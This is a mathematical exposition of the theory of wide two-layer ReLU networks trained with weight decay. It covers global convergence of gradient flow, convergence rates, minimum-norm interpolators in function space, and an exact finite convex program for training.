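The distribution $\rho$ contains more detail than the function needs. Write $\theta=(a,w)$ for all the weights of a neuron. Doubling $\theta$ multiplies the neuron's output by four, so a neuron at $\theta$ has the same effect as $\|\theta\|^2$ units of mass at the point $\theta/\|\theta\|$ on the unit sphere. The projection $\Pi$ makes this replacement for every neuron at once. For every continuous function $\varphi$ on the sphere,

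$$\int\varphi\,d(\Pi\rho)=\int\|\theta\|^2\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right)d\rho(\theta).$$

The network function stays the same. Setting $\varphi=1$ shows what happens to weight decay:

$$\frac\lambda2\int\left(a^2+\|w\|^2\right)d\rho=\frac\lambda2\,(\Pi\rho)(\text{sphere}).$$

So weight decay is $\lambda/2$ times the total mass of the projected measure.

This sphere has one more dimension than the sphere of neuron directions because it includes the output weight. The sign of $a$ is part of the position, so the mass is never negative. A balanced neuron has $|a|=\|w\|$. If its signed amount in $\mu$ is $\alpha=a\|w\|$, its mass on the larger sphere is $a^2+\|w\|^2=2|\alpha|$ and its penalty is $\lambda|\alpha|$, as before. An unbalanced neuron with the same $\alpha$ has a larger penalty, but the equations above imply that $a^2-\|w\|^2$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda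 t}$, so weight decay removes the difference during training.

For balanced neurons, the flow on the sphere of directions takes a simple form. Let

$$g(u)=\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\max(0,u\cdot x_i),$$

the correlation that Bengio and colleagues used in their stopping test. A neuron with positive output weight then follows

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=2\left(g(u)-\lambda\right)\alpha,\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=\nabla g(u),$$

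where $\nabla$ is the gradient along the sphere. For a negative output weight, $|\alpha|$ and $u$ follow the same equations with $-g$ in place of $g$. Mass grows where $g$ exceeds $\lambda$, shrinks where $g$ is below $\lambda$, and drifts uphill on $g$ at a speed that doesn't depend on its amount. Chizat (2019), in *Sparse Optimization on Measures with Over-parameterized Gradient Descent*, identifies this combination of transport and growth as steepest descent for another distance between measures, the Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao metric.

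The mass in each direction grows at a rate proportional to the mass already there, so a direction without neurons stays empty, even if it would be useful, unless neurons drift into it.

### How a narrow network gets stuck

A measure is optimal if $|g|\le\lambda$ everywhere and $g=\pm\lambda$ wherever it has mass, with the sign of the mass. The flow stops whenever $g$ takes these values and is flat where there is mass, so it can stop at a measure that is not optimal because $|g|>\lambda$ somewhere else.

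In the two-point example, training can settle at a suboptimal network. This happens when $\lambda=0.2$ and training starts from the network for $|x|$, which has one neuron pointing east and one pointing west. The east neuron is active only on $x=1$ and the west neuron only on $x=-1$. Weight decay pulls both predictions below 1, and the resulting residuals turn the neurons towards $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$, where each has the largest output on its own training point. The neurons approach these directions but never pass them. Each neuron's amount settles at about 0.61, both predictions at about 0.86 and the objective at about 0.263, whereas a single neuron pointing north achieves an objective of 0.19.

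At north, $g$ is about 0.283, which exceeds $\lambda$. This network has no neuron there with a positive output weight. If it had one, however small, the neuron would grow at a rate of about 0.17 per unit of time and break up the two-neuron solution.

### The theorem of Chizat and Bach

The theorem for networks of ReLU type makes the following assumptions:

- The loss is a smooth convex function of the predictions.
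- A neuron's output and its penalty both scale with the square of its weights, and the output depends smoothly on the weights.
- The initial distribution lies in a bounded region of weight space and separates a small sphere around the origin from a larger one, so that every continuous path from one to the other meets it. A uniform distribution on a sphere around the origin satisfies this, but no finite set of neurons does.
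- The potential satisfies a technical regularity condition, which Chizat and Bach believe has no practical importance.
- The flow $\rho_t$ converges as $t\to\infty$. (It is enough for $\Pi\rho_t$ to converge.)

The limit is then a global minimiser over all measures.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the flow converges to a distribution that is not optimal. The limiting potential $V$ is then negative in some direction of weight space. Choose a small $\eta>0$ and let $K$ be the set of points on the sphere where $V<-\eta$. By the regularity condition, we can choose $\eta$ so that $V$ has a non-zero slope along the boundary of $K$. Neurons moving downhill on $V$ can't leave $K$ through this boundary. Late in training the actual potential is close to $V$, so neurons can't leave $K$ under the actual flow either.

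Because $V$ scales with the square of the weights, it also decreases as a neuron in $K$ moves away from the origin. The flow therefore pushes the neuron outwards. Its weights grow at least as fast as $e^{\eta t}$, so its mass on the sphere grows at least as fast as $e^{2\eta t}$. All this mass is positive, so no other neuron can cancel it, and the projected measure has to leave any small neighbourhood of its supposed limit.

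This argument needs some neurons to be in $K$ late in training, after the initial ones have moved. Chizat and Bach show that $K$ contains neurons at every finite time. The flow is continuous, so it can stretch the initial surface of neurons but cannot tear a hole in it. A neuron also cannot reach the origin in finite time, because its speed is at most a constant times its distance from the origin. The neurons therefore still separate a small sphere from a large one, and some of them lie in $K$. The mass can collapse onto a few atoms only in the infinite-time limit.

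The theorem implies that for every $\varepsilon$, any suitably initialised finite network that is wide enough eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. It follows the infinite network until it is that close, then stays there because training never increases the objective. The theorem gives no formula for the width required.

In experiments, the width needed for training to succeed was often small. Chizat and Bach generated labels with a four-neuron ReLU network in two dimensions and trained networks of different widths on them without weight decay. Training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100. When a 20-neuron network generated the labels in 100 dimensions, slightly more than 20 neurons were enough. Training only the output weights gave far worse results at the same widths.

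### Assumptions that are hard to remove

With weight decay, the total mass of the projected measures stays bounded during training, but the measures might still never converge. Chizat and Bach would find this surprising but could not rule it out. With the logistic loss and no weight decay, the weights grow without bound, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The smoothness assumption excludes the ReLU network in its usual form, since the derivative of $a\max(0,w\cdot x)$ jumps at $w=0$ when $a\neq0$. Chizat and Bach therefore replace each coordinate $w_k$ by $\theta_k|\theta_k|$ and the output weight by a fixed sign. The new network represents the same functions, and its neurons are differentiable if the inputs come from a distribution with a density. That covers the expected loss over a continuous population, but with a finite training set the loss still has a kink at each hyperplane $w\cdot x_i=0$.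 Because the sum of the $\theta_k^2$ equals the sum of the $|w_k|$, the penalty on a neuron now uses the absolute values of its input weights instead of their Euclidean length, and the minimiser can differ from that of ordinary weight decay.

*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for training ReLU networks in the same limit to reach the lowest possible expected loss. The initial neurons again have to cover all directions, and the result again depends on a regularity property like the one Chizat and Bach assume. A shorter, later summary in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) states the ReLU result for any initial distribution with a density, again only for flows that converge.

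### How fast the flow converges

Chizat's 2019 paper gives rates for problems with a penalty on total mass. It assumes that the optimal measure is unique and has finitely many atoms, and that it is non-degenerate in the following sense:

- The dual certificate $g/\lambda$ reaches $\pm1$ only at the atoms.
- At each atom it curves away from $\pm1$, so that its second derivatives there are not degenerate.
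- Small changes to the masses and positions of the atoms change the function to first order, and no combination of such changes cancels out.

Once the objective is below a certain level, its distance from the optimum shrinks exponentially, regardless of how many neurons there are or how they are arranged. Gradient descent with small steps therefore needs a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, whereas a method that places a grid on a $d$-dimensional space of positions requires computation of order $\varepsilon^{-d}$.

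The two-point example shows why the rate depends on weight decay. At the optimum both residuals are $\lambda/2$, so near north $g=\lambda\cos\delta$, where $\delta$ is the angle from north. Once the predictions have settled, a positive neuron at a small angle turns towards north according to

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=-\lambda\sin\delta .$$

Halving a small angle takes about $0.69/\lambda$ units of time, which is 3.5 for $\lambda=0.2$ and 35 for $\lambda=0.02$. Without weight decay the residuals vanish and the remaining neurons stop where they are. Chizat also finds, for signed measures in general, that the local rate is of order $\lambda$ when neurons still have to gather at the atoms, and that the exponential rate disappears at $\lambda=0$. In the experiments, on a smooth variant of the ReLU network and on a problem from signal processing, convergence was exponential whenever $\lambda$ was positive,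 and faster for larger $\lambda$.

Chizat also proves convergence from a start far from the optimum, provided that directions move slowly compared with the growth of mass, at least early on, and that the initial neurons are dense enough. The density condition requires a number of neurons exponential in the dimension, which Chizat shows is unavoidable under these assumptions. Chizat acknowledges that the global bound has little practical use for neural networks, because the dimension is large and nobody knows how to check non-degeneracy in advance. The theory also requires a neuron's output to be twice differentiable in its parameters, which rules out the ReLU. The local analysis still explains the numerical behaviour well.

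### Without weight decay, the start matters

If $\lambda=0$ and the network can fit the data, the theorem of Chizat and Bach guarantees zero loss at the limit but doesn't determine which interpolating function training reaches, since that depends on the initial weights.

Linear regression suggests a way to describe this dependence, because gradient descent from a non-zero start there finds the interpolating weight vector closest to that start. The corresponding idea for networks is to replace weight decay, which measures the weights' distance from zero, with their distance from the initial distribution. *On the Effect of Initialization* (Neumayer, Chizat and Unser, 2023) develops this idea for infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks. Researchers often use the regularisation path, the family of optimal solutions for different penalty strengths, as a stand-in for the path of gradient descent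 from zero. The paper modifies the regularisation path for a non-zero initial distribution and varies the scale of that distribution, which gives what it calls the scaling path.

The modified problem is still non-convex in the weights, but it has a convex counterpart. Unbalanced optimal transport, a theory of distances between measures in which mass can change in amount as well as move, links the two. A neuron's mass on the sphere increases when its weights grow and moves when they rotate.

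At one end of the scaling path, called the kernel regime, the initial weights are very large. Small relative changes are enough to fit the data, so the neurons hardly turn and training behaves like a kernel method with fixed features. At the other end, called the rich regime, the initial scale goes to zero and neurons can change direction substantially. Neumayer and colleagues prove that the path connects the two regimes continuously. In their experiments, the path resembled the final states of gradient descent at intermediate scales too. This supports using the path as an approximation, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent minimises the distance from its starting point.

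### Results since 2025

The 2026 paper by Chizat and colleagues gives a rate for infinitely wide ReLU networks without weight decay. In their setting the inputs are uniform on the sphere in $\mathbb R^d$, the loss is the expected squared error, and the labels come from another infinitely wide network whose mass has a smooth density that is positive everywhere. If training starts close enough to this target, the loss falls at least as fast as a constant times

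$$t^{-\left(1+\frac{2\gamma+2}{d}\right)},$$

where $\gamma\ge d/2$ counts the square-integrable derivatives of the initial density. The target density needs one more derivative. For targets of this kind, even convergence without a rate had been open.

The decay is polynomial because fine detail in the density hardly affects the function. The paper shows this in a simpler model on a torus. With the smoothness that corresponds to ReLU networks, making a ripple in the density twice as fine multiplies the time it takes to fade by $2^d$. In Chizat's earlier theorem, the mass only had to gather at a few isolated points, and weight decay concentrated it there.

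The new theorem requires all mass to be positive and symmetric under $u\mapsto-u$, so the network can represent only even functions, up to an added constant. If negative mass were also allowed, many pairs of positive and negative densities would represent the same target, and it is unclear which pair the flow should approach. The flow must also start close to the target. This may be necessary, since finite ReLU networks can have strict local minima in the same kind of problem. However, in experiments on the circle with 800 neurons per network, training converged to the target even from starting points that the theorem doesn't cover.

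*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends the escape argument beyond functions with an exact scaling law. The results cover the smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU, and attention layers with infinitely many heads. In one construction for GELU and SiLU, they look for escaping neurons among those with large input weights, because both activations are close to the ReLU for large inputs. They also allow Gaussian initial weights, which are common in practice but violate the 2018 assumption that the initial weights lie in a bounded region. Their training objective has no weight decay, and they still have to assume that the flow converges.

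For finite networks, Petit and colleagues list guarantees in several special cases. One covers wide two-layer networks with fixed output weights and linearly independent training inputs, where the squared loss falls exponentially. Others require the kernel regime, a start near a good solution or a special data distribution. They write that a general theory for finite nonlinear networks trained from arbitrary initial weights "remains elusive".

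## What minimum-norm networks look like as functions (from 2019)

Approximation theorists have traditionally studied how many neurons a network needs to approximate a given function. Weight decay penalises the neurons' total mass rather than their number, but before 2019 theorists had only bounds on the minimum mass needed to represent a function. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) found the exact minimum for networks with one real input. Their formula also shows which functions fit a data set with the least mass.

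### The cost of a kink

Savarese and colleagues leave the biases out of their penalty. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice in weight decay.

A neuron with one real input computes $a\max(0,wx+b)$ and has its kink at $t=-b/w$. Rescaling it so that $|w|=1$ reduces its penalty, without the factor $\lambda$, to $|a|$, wherever the kink is. The neuron then has the form $a\max(0,x-t)$, active to the right of its kink, or $a\max(0,t-x)$, active to the left. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the distributions of right-active and left-active mass over the kink positions. The network is

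$$f(x)=\int\max(0,x-t)\,d\mu_+(t)+\int\max(0,t-x)\,d\mu_-(t)+c,$$

with an unpenalised constant $c$.

At its kink, the slope of a right-active neuron with $a=1$ rises from 0 to 1, and that of a left-active one rises from $-1$ to 0. Both add 1 to the slope of $f$, so $f''=\mu_++\mu_-$. (For a finite network, $f''$ consists of point masses at the kinks, and $\int|f''|$ is the total variation of the slope.) Far to the left only the left-active neurons contribute to the slope, and far to the right only the right-active ones, so

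$$f'(-\infty)+f'(\infty)=\int d\mu_+-\int d\mu_- .$$

The total mass is therefore at least $\int|f''|$ and also at least $|f'(-\infty)+f'(\infty)|$. Savarese and colleagues prove that the larger of these numbers is always enough:

$$R(f)=\max\left(\int|f''(x)|\,dx,\;\big|f'(-\infty)+f'(\infty)\big|\right).$$

The proof uses the identity $\max(0,x-t)-\max(0,t-x)=x-t$, so reversing a neuron's direction changes the function only by a straight line. We can split each kink between a right-active and a left-active neuron of the same sign without increasing the norm, and choose the splits so that the slopes at the two ends match those of $f$. If the end slopes are too steep for this, pairs of neurons with opposite signs supply the missing slope, and the norm rises to $|f'(-\infty)+f'(\infty)|$.

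The end slopes of $|x|$ cancel, so its minimum norm is the total variation of its slope, which is 2. The function $x$ has no kink, but its end slopes add up to 2, so its minimum norm is also 2. A constant function has minimum norm 0.

Many papers add an unpenalised affine term $a_0x+b_0$ to the network, called a skip connection. The penalty on $f$ is then just $\int|f''|$, which is zero for straight lines. We include this term from here on, except where stated.

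### Joining the dots and its alternatives

The data determine the average slope of $f$ between neighbouring points. From one gap to the next, the slope must change by at least the difference between these averages. Connecting the points with straight lines changes it by exactly that much, so no interpolating function has a smaller total change in slope.

Suppose the data points are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,3)$. The average slopes between consecutive points are 0, 1 and 2, so the least possible norm is 2. Joining the points with straight lines gives a function with kinks at $x=1$ and $x=2$, where the slope rises by 1 each time. We can also extend the first line to the right and the last line to the left until they meet at $x=1.5$. This gives a function with a single kink, where the slope rises by 2. Both functions have norm 2.

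Savarese and colleagues saw such ties when they trained one network with 20 neurons and another with 100 on the same ten points, using very weak weight decay. Both networks reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but computed different functions, because a gradual change in slope adds no more to the cost than an abrupt one.

In *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (2021), Hanin described all the minimum-cost interpolators. At each interior data point, compare the average slopes of the gaps on either side. The data bend upwards there if the slope increases and downwards if it decreases. The rules are then:

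- Up to the second data point, and from the second-last onwards, $f$ is straight.
- Across a gap whose two end points bend in opposite directions, or where at least one doesn't bend, $f$ is straight.
- Along a run of points that all bend upwards, $f$ can be any convex piecewise linear function through them that stays above the extensions of the straight lines before and after the run. If the points bend downwards, $f$ is concave and stays below those extensions.

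In the four-point example, $f$ is free only between $x=1$ and $x=2$. It can be any convex function with

$$\max(0,\,2x-3)\le f(x)\le x-1 .$$

The upper limit connects the data points with straight lines, and the lower limit has a single kink. Every function between them also has norm 2, including functions with thousands of kinks. In *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Ergen and Pilanci (2021) also obtain straight lines between the data points, using convex duality, and find that several global optima can give different predictions.

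### A sphere instead of a cylinder

When biases are free, a neuron consists of a unit vector $w$ and an arbitrary threshold. With two real inputs, $w$ is a point on a circle and the threshold is a point on a line, so the possible neurons form an infinite cylinder. With one input, $w$ is either $1$ or $-1$, so they form two parallel lines. A unit of mass on either line changes the function's slope by 1, regardless of where the kink is.

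Penalising the biases puts the neurons back on the sphere, where $w^2+b^2=1$. A unit of mass with its kink at $t=-b/w$ then changes the slope by only $|w|=1/\sqrt{1+t^2}$, so a given change of slope needs more mass the farther the kink is from the origin. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the cost of a function is

$$\int\sqrt{1+x^2}\,|f''(x)|\,dx .$$

This breaks the tie between the two extreme interpolators in the four-point example. The one that joins adjacent points with straight lines now has a penalty of $\sqrt2+\sqrt5\approx3.650$, while the one with a single kink has a penalty of $2\sqrt{1+1.5^2}\approx3.606$.

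The single kink has a smaller norm because of the triangle inequality. On the sphere, a kink at $t$ with slope change $c$ contributes the length of the vector $c\,(1,-t)$ to the norm. Merging two kinks adds their vectors, here $(1,-1)+(1,-2)=(2,-3)$, and leaves the function unchanged to the left and right of both kinks. The length of the sum is less than the sum of the lengths, unless the vectors point in the same direction. On the cylinder, a kink contributes only $|c|$, so merging kinks whose slope changes have the same sign doesn't change the norm.

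A dual certificate rules out every other interpolator. Let $\eta$ be the function that takes the values 0, 1.387, 2.219 and 0 at $x=0,1,2,3$, is linear between these points and is zero elsewhere. Integrating by parts twice shows that $\int\eta f''$ depends only on the values of $f$ at these four points, so it equals $1.387+2.219=3.606$ for every interpolator. Since $\eta$ never exceeds $\sqrt{1+x^2}$, no interpolator can have a norm below 3.606. The functions $\eta$ and $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ are equal only at $x=1.5$, so an interpolator with norm 3.606 can have a kink only there.

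Boursier and Flammarion prove uniqueness for any data set with one real input. They first show that an optimal function needs at most one kink per gap, and fewer than $n$ kinks in total. The slopes with which $f$ enters and leaves a gap determine where the kink is and how much it adds to the norm. The problem therefore reduces to choosing one slope per data point, and they show that the best choice is unique.

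The unique minimiser often has the fewest kinks of any interpolator, but not always. In a run of points that bend the same way, one kink can produce the bend at two neighbouring points, so a run of four bending points needs only two kinks. Those two kinks can be placed in only one way, and an arrangement with more kinks can have a smaller norm. The theorem therefore excludes data with six or more consecutive points in convex or concave position, with no three in a row on a line. It can still apply to data from a piecewise linear function, but not to densely sampled data from a parabola.

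One experiment used 200 neurons, $\lambda=10^{-3}$ and no skip connection. Penalising the biases gave a function with two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. Without the bias penalty, the kinks were scattered, and the function was almost smooth where the other had a sharp corner. When training started from small weights, the functions were sparse with or without the bias penalty. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to implicit bias, since gradient descent updates biases in the same way as other weights.

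The strength of the effect depends on where the data lie. If we shift the four points so that the single kink falls at $x=0$, the one-kink function has norm 2 and the function that joins the dots has norm about 2.24. If we instead shift the original points 100 units to the right, the two norms differ by less than a millionth. The minimiser is still unique, but the difference is so small that a trained network could easily end up with several kinks.

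### Several inputs

Let $p$ be the number of real inputs, so that $d=p+1$. A neuron $a\max(0,w\cdot x-b)$ with $\|w\|=1$ has a kink along the hyperplane $w\cdot x=b$ and is linear on either side. For one input, the second derivative gives the mass at each kink directly. With several inputs, many kinks pass through the same point, and the second derivatives there combine their effects. Savarese and colleagues considered integrating the size of the matrix of second derivatives over all of space, but found that the integral, suitably normalised, is zero for some bump-shaped functions whose minimum network norm is positive.

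Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, solved the problem with a tool from medical imaging. Their derivation starts from a network with a smooth density $\alpha(w,b)$ of neurons:

1. Take the Laplacian $\Delta f$, the sum of the second derivatives in the coordinate directions. A single neuron has zero Laplacian except on its crease. For the whole network, $\Delta f(x)$ is therefore the total density of the neurons whose creases pass through $x$.
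2. Recover the density on each hyperplane from these totals at each point. The Radon transform makes this possible. It replaces a function on space by its integrals over all hyperplanes, much as a CT scanner measures the total density of tissue along each line through the body. Its inversion theory shows that we have to differentiate $p-1$ more times and then integrate over each hyperplane.
3. Integrate the absolute value of the resulting density over all hyperplanes.

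Write $\mathcal Rf(w,b)$ for the integral of $f$ over the hyperplane $w\cdot x=b$. If $p$ is odd and $f$ is smooth and decays fast enough, the cost is

$$\|f\|_{\mathcal R}=\frac{1}{2(2\pi)^{p-1}}\int\!\!\int\left|\frac{\partial^{\,p+1}}{\partial b^{\,p+1}}\,\mathcal Rf(w,b)\right|dw\,db .$$

With one input, a hyperplane is a single point, and the integral of $f$ over it is the value of $f$ there. The formula then involves two derivatives and reduces to $\int|f''|$.

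A finite network has creases and usually grows without bound, so its derivatives and hyperplane integrals do not exist in the ordinary sense. Ongie and colleagues extend the norm to such functions by duality, much as the total-variation norm can be defined as a supremum over continuous functions. For a finite network with unit vectors $w_j$ and distinct creases, the extended norm equals $\sum_j|a_j|$.

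Without the free affine term, the minimum norm needed to represent $f$ also depends on $g$, the average gradient of $f$ over a very large sphere. This minimum norm is at least $\max(\|f\|_{\mathcal R},\,2\|g\|)$ and at most $\|f\|_{\mathcal R}+2\|g\|$. With one input it equals the lower bound, and $|x|+x$ has minimum norm 2, the same as $|x|$. With two inputs $x$ and $y$, the function $|x|+y$ has minimum norm 4, because the neurons for $|x|$ have no slope in the $y$ direction.

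The norm penalises narrow features. Shrinking a bump to $\varepsilon$ times its width without changing its height multiplies its norm by $1/\varepsilon$. For example, the bump $(1-\|x\|^2)^2$ on the unit ball in three dimensions has a norm of about 46, so a copy with radius 0.01 has a norm of about 4,600. Ongie and colleagues point out that if the norm lacked this property, the minimum-norm way to fit the data would be to put a spike at each training point.

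Ongie and colleagues prove that two-layer networks of finite norm, even infinitely wide ones, cannot represent some simple functions. One example with two inputs is the pyramid $\max(0,\,1-\max(|x|,|y|))$. It consists of a few flat pieces, but its creases are line segments that end, whereas a neuron's crease continues to infinity. Finite-norm networks of unlimited width can represent sufficiently smooth functions, but the number of derivatives that guarantees this grows with $p$.

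Ongie and colleagues did not study fitting data. Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, showed that minimising a convex loss plus this norm over all functions always has a solution of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k\max(0,w_k\cdot x-b_k)+u\cdot x+s,\qquad K\le n-d .$$

A result like this is called a representer theorem because it reduces an infinite-dimensional search to one over finitely many parameters. The theorem requires that the training inputs don't all lie on one hyperplane, so that they determine the affine part. In the four-point example, $n-d=2$, which is the number of kinks we get when we join the dots.

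The difficult part of the proof was showing that a minimum exists. Earlier arguments, such as those of Rosset and colleagues and of Bach, relied on the set of neurons being bounded, as the sphere is. On the cylinder, the thresholds in a sequence of ever better networks might go to infinity. Parhi and Nowak prove that a minimiser still exists, and that no crease in a solution needs to lie farther from the origin than the farthest training point. They also warn that other solutions can exist and need not be sparse, as can be seen in Hanin's description of the one-input case.

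### Exact solutions for classification

For classification with labels $\pm1$, the usual constraint is $y_if(x_i)\ge1$, which allows $f(x_i)$ to be larger in magnitude than the label. Drabik and colleagues found all minimum-norm classifiers when the input is a single real number. They group the sorted inputs into segments with the same label and assume that the label switches at least three times, with the first two segments to the left of zero and the last two to the right.

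If the biases are not penalised, the optimal functions are those that pass through the two points on either side of each label switch and bend only within the intermediate segments, downwards where the label is 1 and upwards where it is $-1$. If the penalty includes the biases, exactly one of these functions is optimal. It has one kink in each intermediate segment, where the lines through the neighbouring switches meet, and no classifier that satisfies the constraints has fewer kinks. Boursier and Flammarion had conjectured that the solution is unique but proved only that it is among the sparsest. Unlike in regression, long convex runs are not an exception.

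One of the paper's examples has inputs $-2,-1,1,2$ with labels $1,-1,1,-1$. The lines joining neighbouring points have slopes $-2$, $1$ and $-2$. The slope changes by $3$ at $x=-1$ and by $-3$ at $x=1$, so the cost with free biases is 6. The end slopes add up to $-4$, which is smaller than 6 in absolute value, so by the formula of Savarese and colleagues the cost is also 6 without a skip connection.

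The skip connection makes the best functions easier to find without changing them. Without it, suboptimal networks with costs of 7 and 11 satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum in this example. Drabik and colleagues prove that, with the skip connection, every network satisfying those conditions is globally optimal, whether or not the penalty includes the biases. In their experiments on synthetic data with weakly regularised logistic loss, training with a skip connection consistently came close to the global minimum. Without one, the best runs reached it, but the average run usually ended well above it.

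They also found that very weak weight decay can favour some minimum-norm classifiers over others. With free biases and the logistic loss, a regularised solution must have all the kinks in a segment between the same two neighbouring inputs. Otherwise some training input lies between two kinks, and moving the function there farther towards the correct label lowers the loss without raising the norm. Most minimum-norm classifiers violate this condition, so they can't be limits of the regularised solutions as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

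### Predictions between the data points

For one-dimensional inputs and noiseless labels, Hanin's description implies that every minimum-norm interpolator with free biases is within $2L/n$ of the target on $[0,1]$, provided the target has slope at most $L$ in absolute value and the inputs are the $n$ points $i/n$. Within each gap between inputs, the interpolator's slope lies within the range of the target's average slopes over that gap and its neighbours, so it is also at most $L$ in absolute value. Every $x$ in $[0,1]$ is within $1/n$ of a training point, where the two functions agree, so they differ by at most $2L/n$ at $x$. No method can do better than a constant times $L/n$ with the same information.

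Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, prove a bound for any number of inputs, with the data in the unit ball. They use a different weight from that of Boursier and Flammarion. A neuron $a\max(0,w\cdot x-t)$ with $\|w\|=1$ costs $(1-t)^{(p+2)/4}|a|$, so a neuron is cheap if it is active only on a small cap at the edge of the ball. Let $h$ be the largest distance from any point of the ball to the nearest training input. If the labels are exact, the target $f$ has finite weighted norm and $h$ is small enough, the root-mean-square error of every minimum-norm interpolator is at most a constant times

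$$h^{3/4}\,\|f\| .$$

This rate is the best possible if every training input is at least a fixed multiple of $h$ away from the boundary. A neuron that is active only on a cap thinner than that distance is zero at all the training points, so it can't be detected from the data. Such a neuron can have norm 1 and a root-mean-square size of order $h^{3/4}$.

The exponent $3/4$ doesn't depend on the dimension, but the number of points needed to reach a given $h$ grows like $h^{-p}$. With 20 inputs, halving the bound takes more than 100 million (about $2^{27}$) times as much data. This is consistent with Bach's much better rates for functions of a few projections, since Li and colleagues consider the worst function in the whole space.

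Li and colleagues also show that, conversely, fast convergence of the interpolators proves that the target has finite norm, provided the interpolating networks don't need too many neurons and those neurons are not too close to redundant. If the only known bound on the number of neurons is the number of training points, which is of order $h^{-p}$, the result requires the error to fall faster than $h^{p/2}$. For two or more inputs, this is faster than the $h^{3/4}$ that a finite norm guarantees, so the two results don't yet match. The conditions also concern the fitted networks and are hard to check from the data alone.

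These error bounds don't cover noisy labels, for which a minimum-norm interpolator can do badly. Suppose the inputs $0,\ 0.01,\ 1,\ 1.01$ have labels $1,0,0,1$. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines keeps predictions between 0 and 1 within the range of the data. But the slopes between the points are $-100$, 0 and 100, so extending the steep outer lines until they meet gives the same penalty if the biases aren't penalised. If they are, the extended lines are the unique minimum, with a penalty of about 224, compared with 241 for joining the points. The extended lines meet at $x=0.505$, where the network outputs $-49.5$, so the sparser function is much worse in this example.

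Weight decay with a larger $\lambda$ avoids this, because the network no longer has to fit every label. The constant $\frac12$ has a squared loss of 0.5 and no penalty, so its total of loss and penalty is lower than the spike's for any $\lambda$ above about 0.0022. For interpolation, Drabik and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Joshi, Vardi and Srebro on minimum-norm regression with noisy labels and one input variable. Depending on the error measure, the overfitting can be tempered, where the error settles above the best possible level, or catastrophic, where it grows without bound. Boursier and Flammarion say it is unclear whether sparsity helps generalisation, since the known bounds depend on the norm and not on the number of neurons.

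Parhi and Nowak prove a similar bound to Bach's for classifiers with free biases. The bound is useful only if a function of small norm fits the data. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2025), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers*, cite a proof by Ardeshir and colleagues that minimising the two-layer norm is poorly suited to learning parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Parity depends on a single projection of the input, the number of ones, but it switches at every step along that projection, so a network that uses only this projection needs many kinks. The effect of extra layers on the norm depends on their type. Parkinson and colleagues find that linear layers favour functions that vary in few directions. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, prove that for one input variable and their choice of norm, further ReLU layers enlarge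 the set of functions within a given norm by at most a constant factor.

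## An exact convex program of finite size (from 2020)

Before 2020, the convex description of training had infinitely many variables, and its algorithms had to search the whole sphere for each new neuron. The best exact method for finite networks was a brute-force search over every way each of the $m$ neurons could divide the training points into active and inactive ones, which took on the order of $2^m n^{dm}$ steps. For 10 neurons and 100 training points with one real input, this is about $10^{43}$ steps. Pilanci and Ergen replaced the search with a convex program of finite size. It gives the exact optimum for any sufficiently wide network with weight decay, and its size doesn't depend on the width.

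### Activation patterns and cones

Every training point $x_i$ defines a hyperplane $w\cdot x_i=0$ in the space of input weights $w$. A neuron is active on $x_i$ if its weights lie on one side of this hyperplane and inactive if they lie on the other side. The $n$ hyperplanes all pass through the origin, so they cut weight space into cones. Neurons in the same cone are active on the same training points. The list of these points is their activation pattern, and the cone is the activation cone of that pattern.

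Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs. For the $k$-th pattern, let $D_k$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active point and a 0 for each inactive one. The cone, including its boundary, is

$$K_k=\{w:\ (2D_k-I)\,Xw\ge 0\},$$

which requires $w\cdot x_i\ge 0$ at the active points and $w\cdot x_i\le 0$ at the others. Within the cone, a neuron's outputs on the training points are $D_kXw$, which is linear in $w$. The cone is also convex, and the sum of any two vectors in it lies in it too. Everything below follows from these two facts.

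If $r$ is the rank of $X$, meaning the number of linearly independent inputs, then the number of cones satisfies

$$P\le 2\sum_{\ell=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{\ell}.$$

With one real input and a bias, $r=2$ and the bound is $2n$, because a direction that turns once around the circle crosses each of the $n$ lines twice. For 100 points, the bound is 200 at rank 2, 9,902 at rank 3 and about 3.8 trillion at rank 10.

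The bound is exact if every set of $r$ inputs is linearly independent. Otherwise there can be fewer patterns. Zeger and Pilanci give the example of the inputs $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(1,0)$. A neuron is active on $(2,2)$ exactly when it is active on $(3,3)$, so there are only four patterns, including the one with no active points, whereas the bound is six.

### The program

The program has two vectors for each cone, $v_k^+$ for neurons with positive output weights and $v_k^-$ for neurons with negative ones. It is

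$$\min_{v_k^+,\,v_k^-\in K_k}\ \frac12\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{P}D_kX\,(v_k^+-v_k^-)-y\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{P}\big(\|v_k^+\|+\|v_k^-\|\big).$$

The predictions are linear in the variables, so the squared error is convex in them. The norms and the cones are convex too. The program has $2dP$ variables and $2nP$ linear inequalities.

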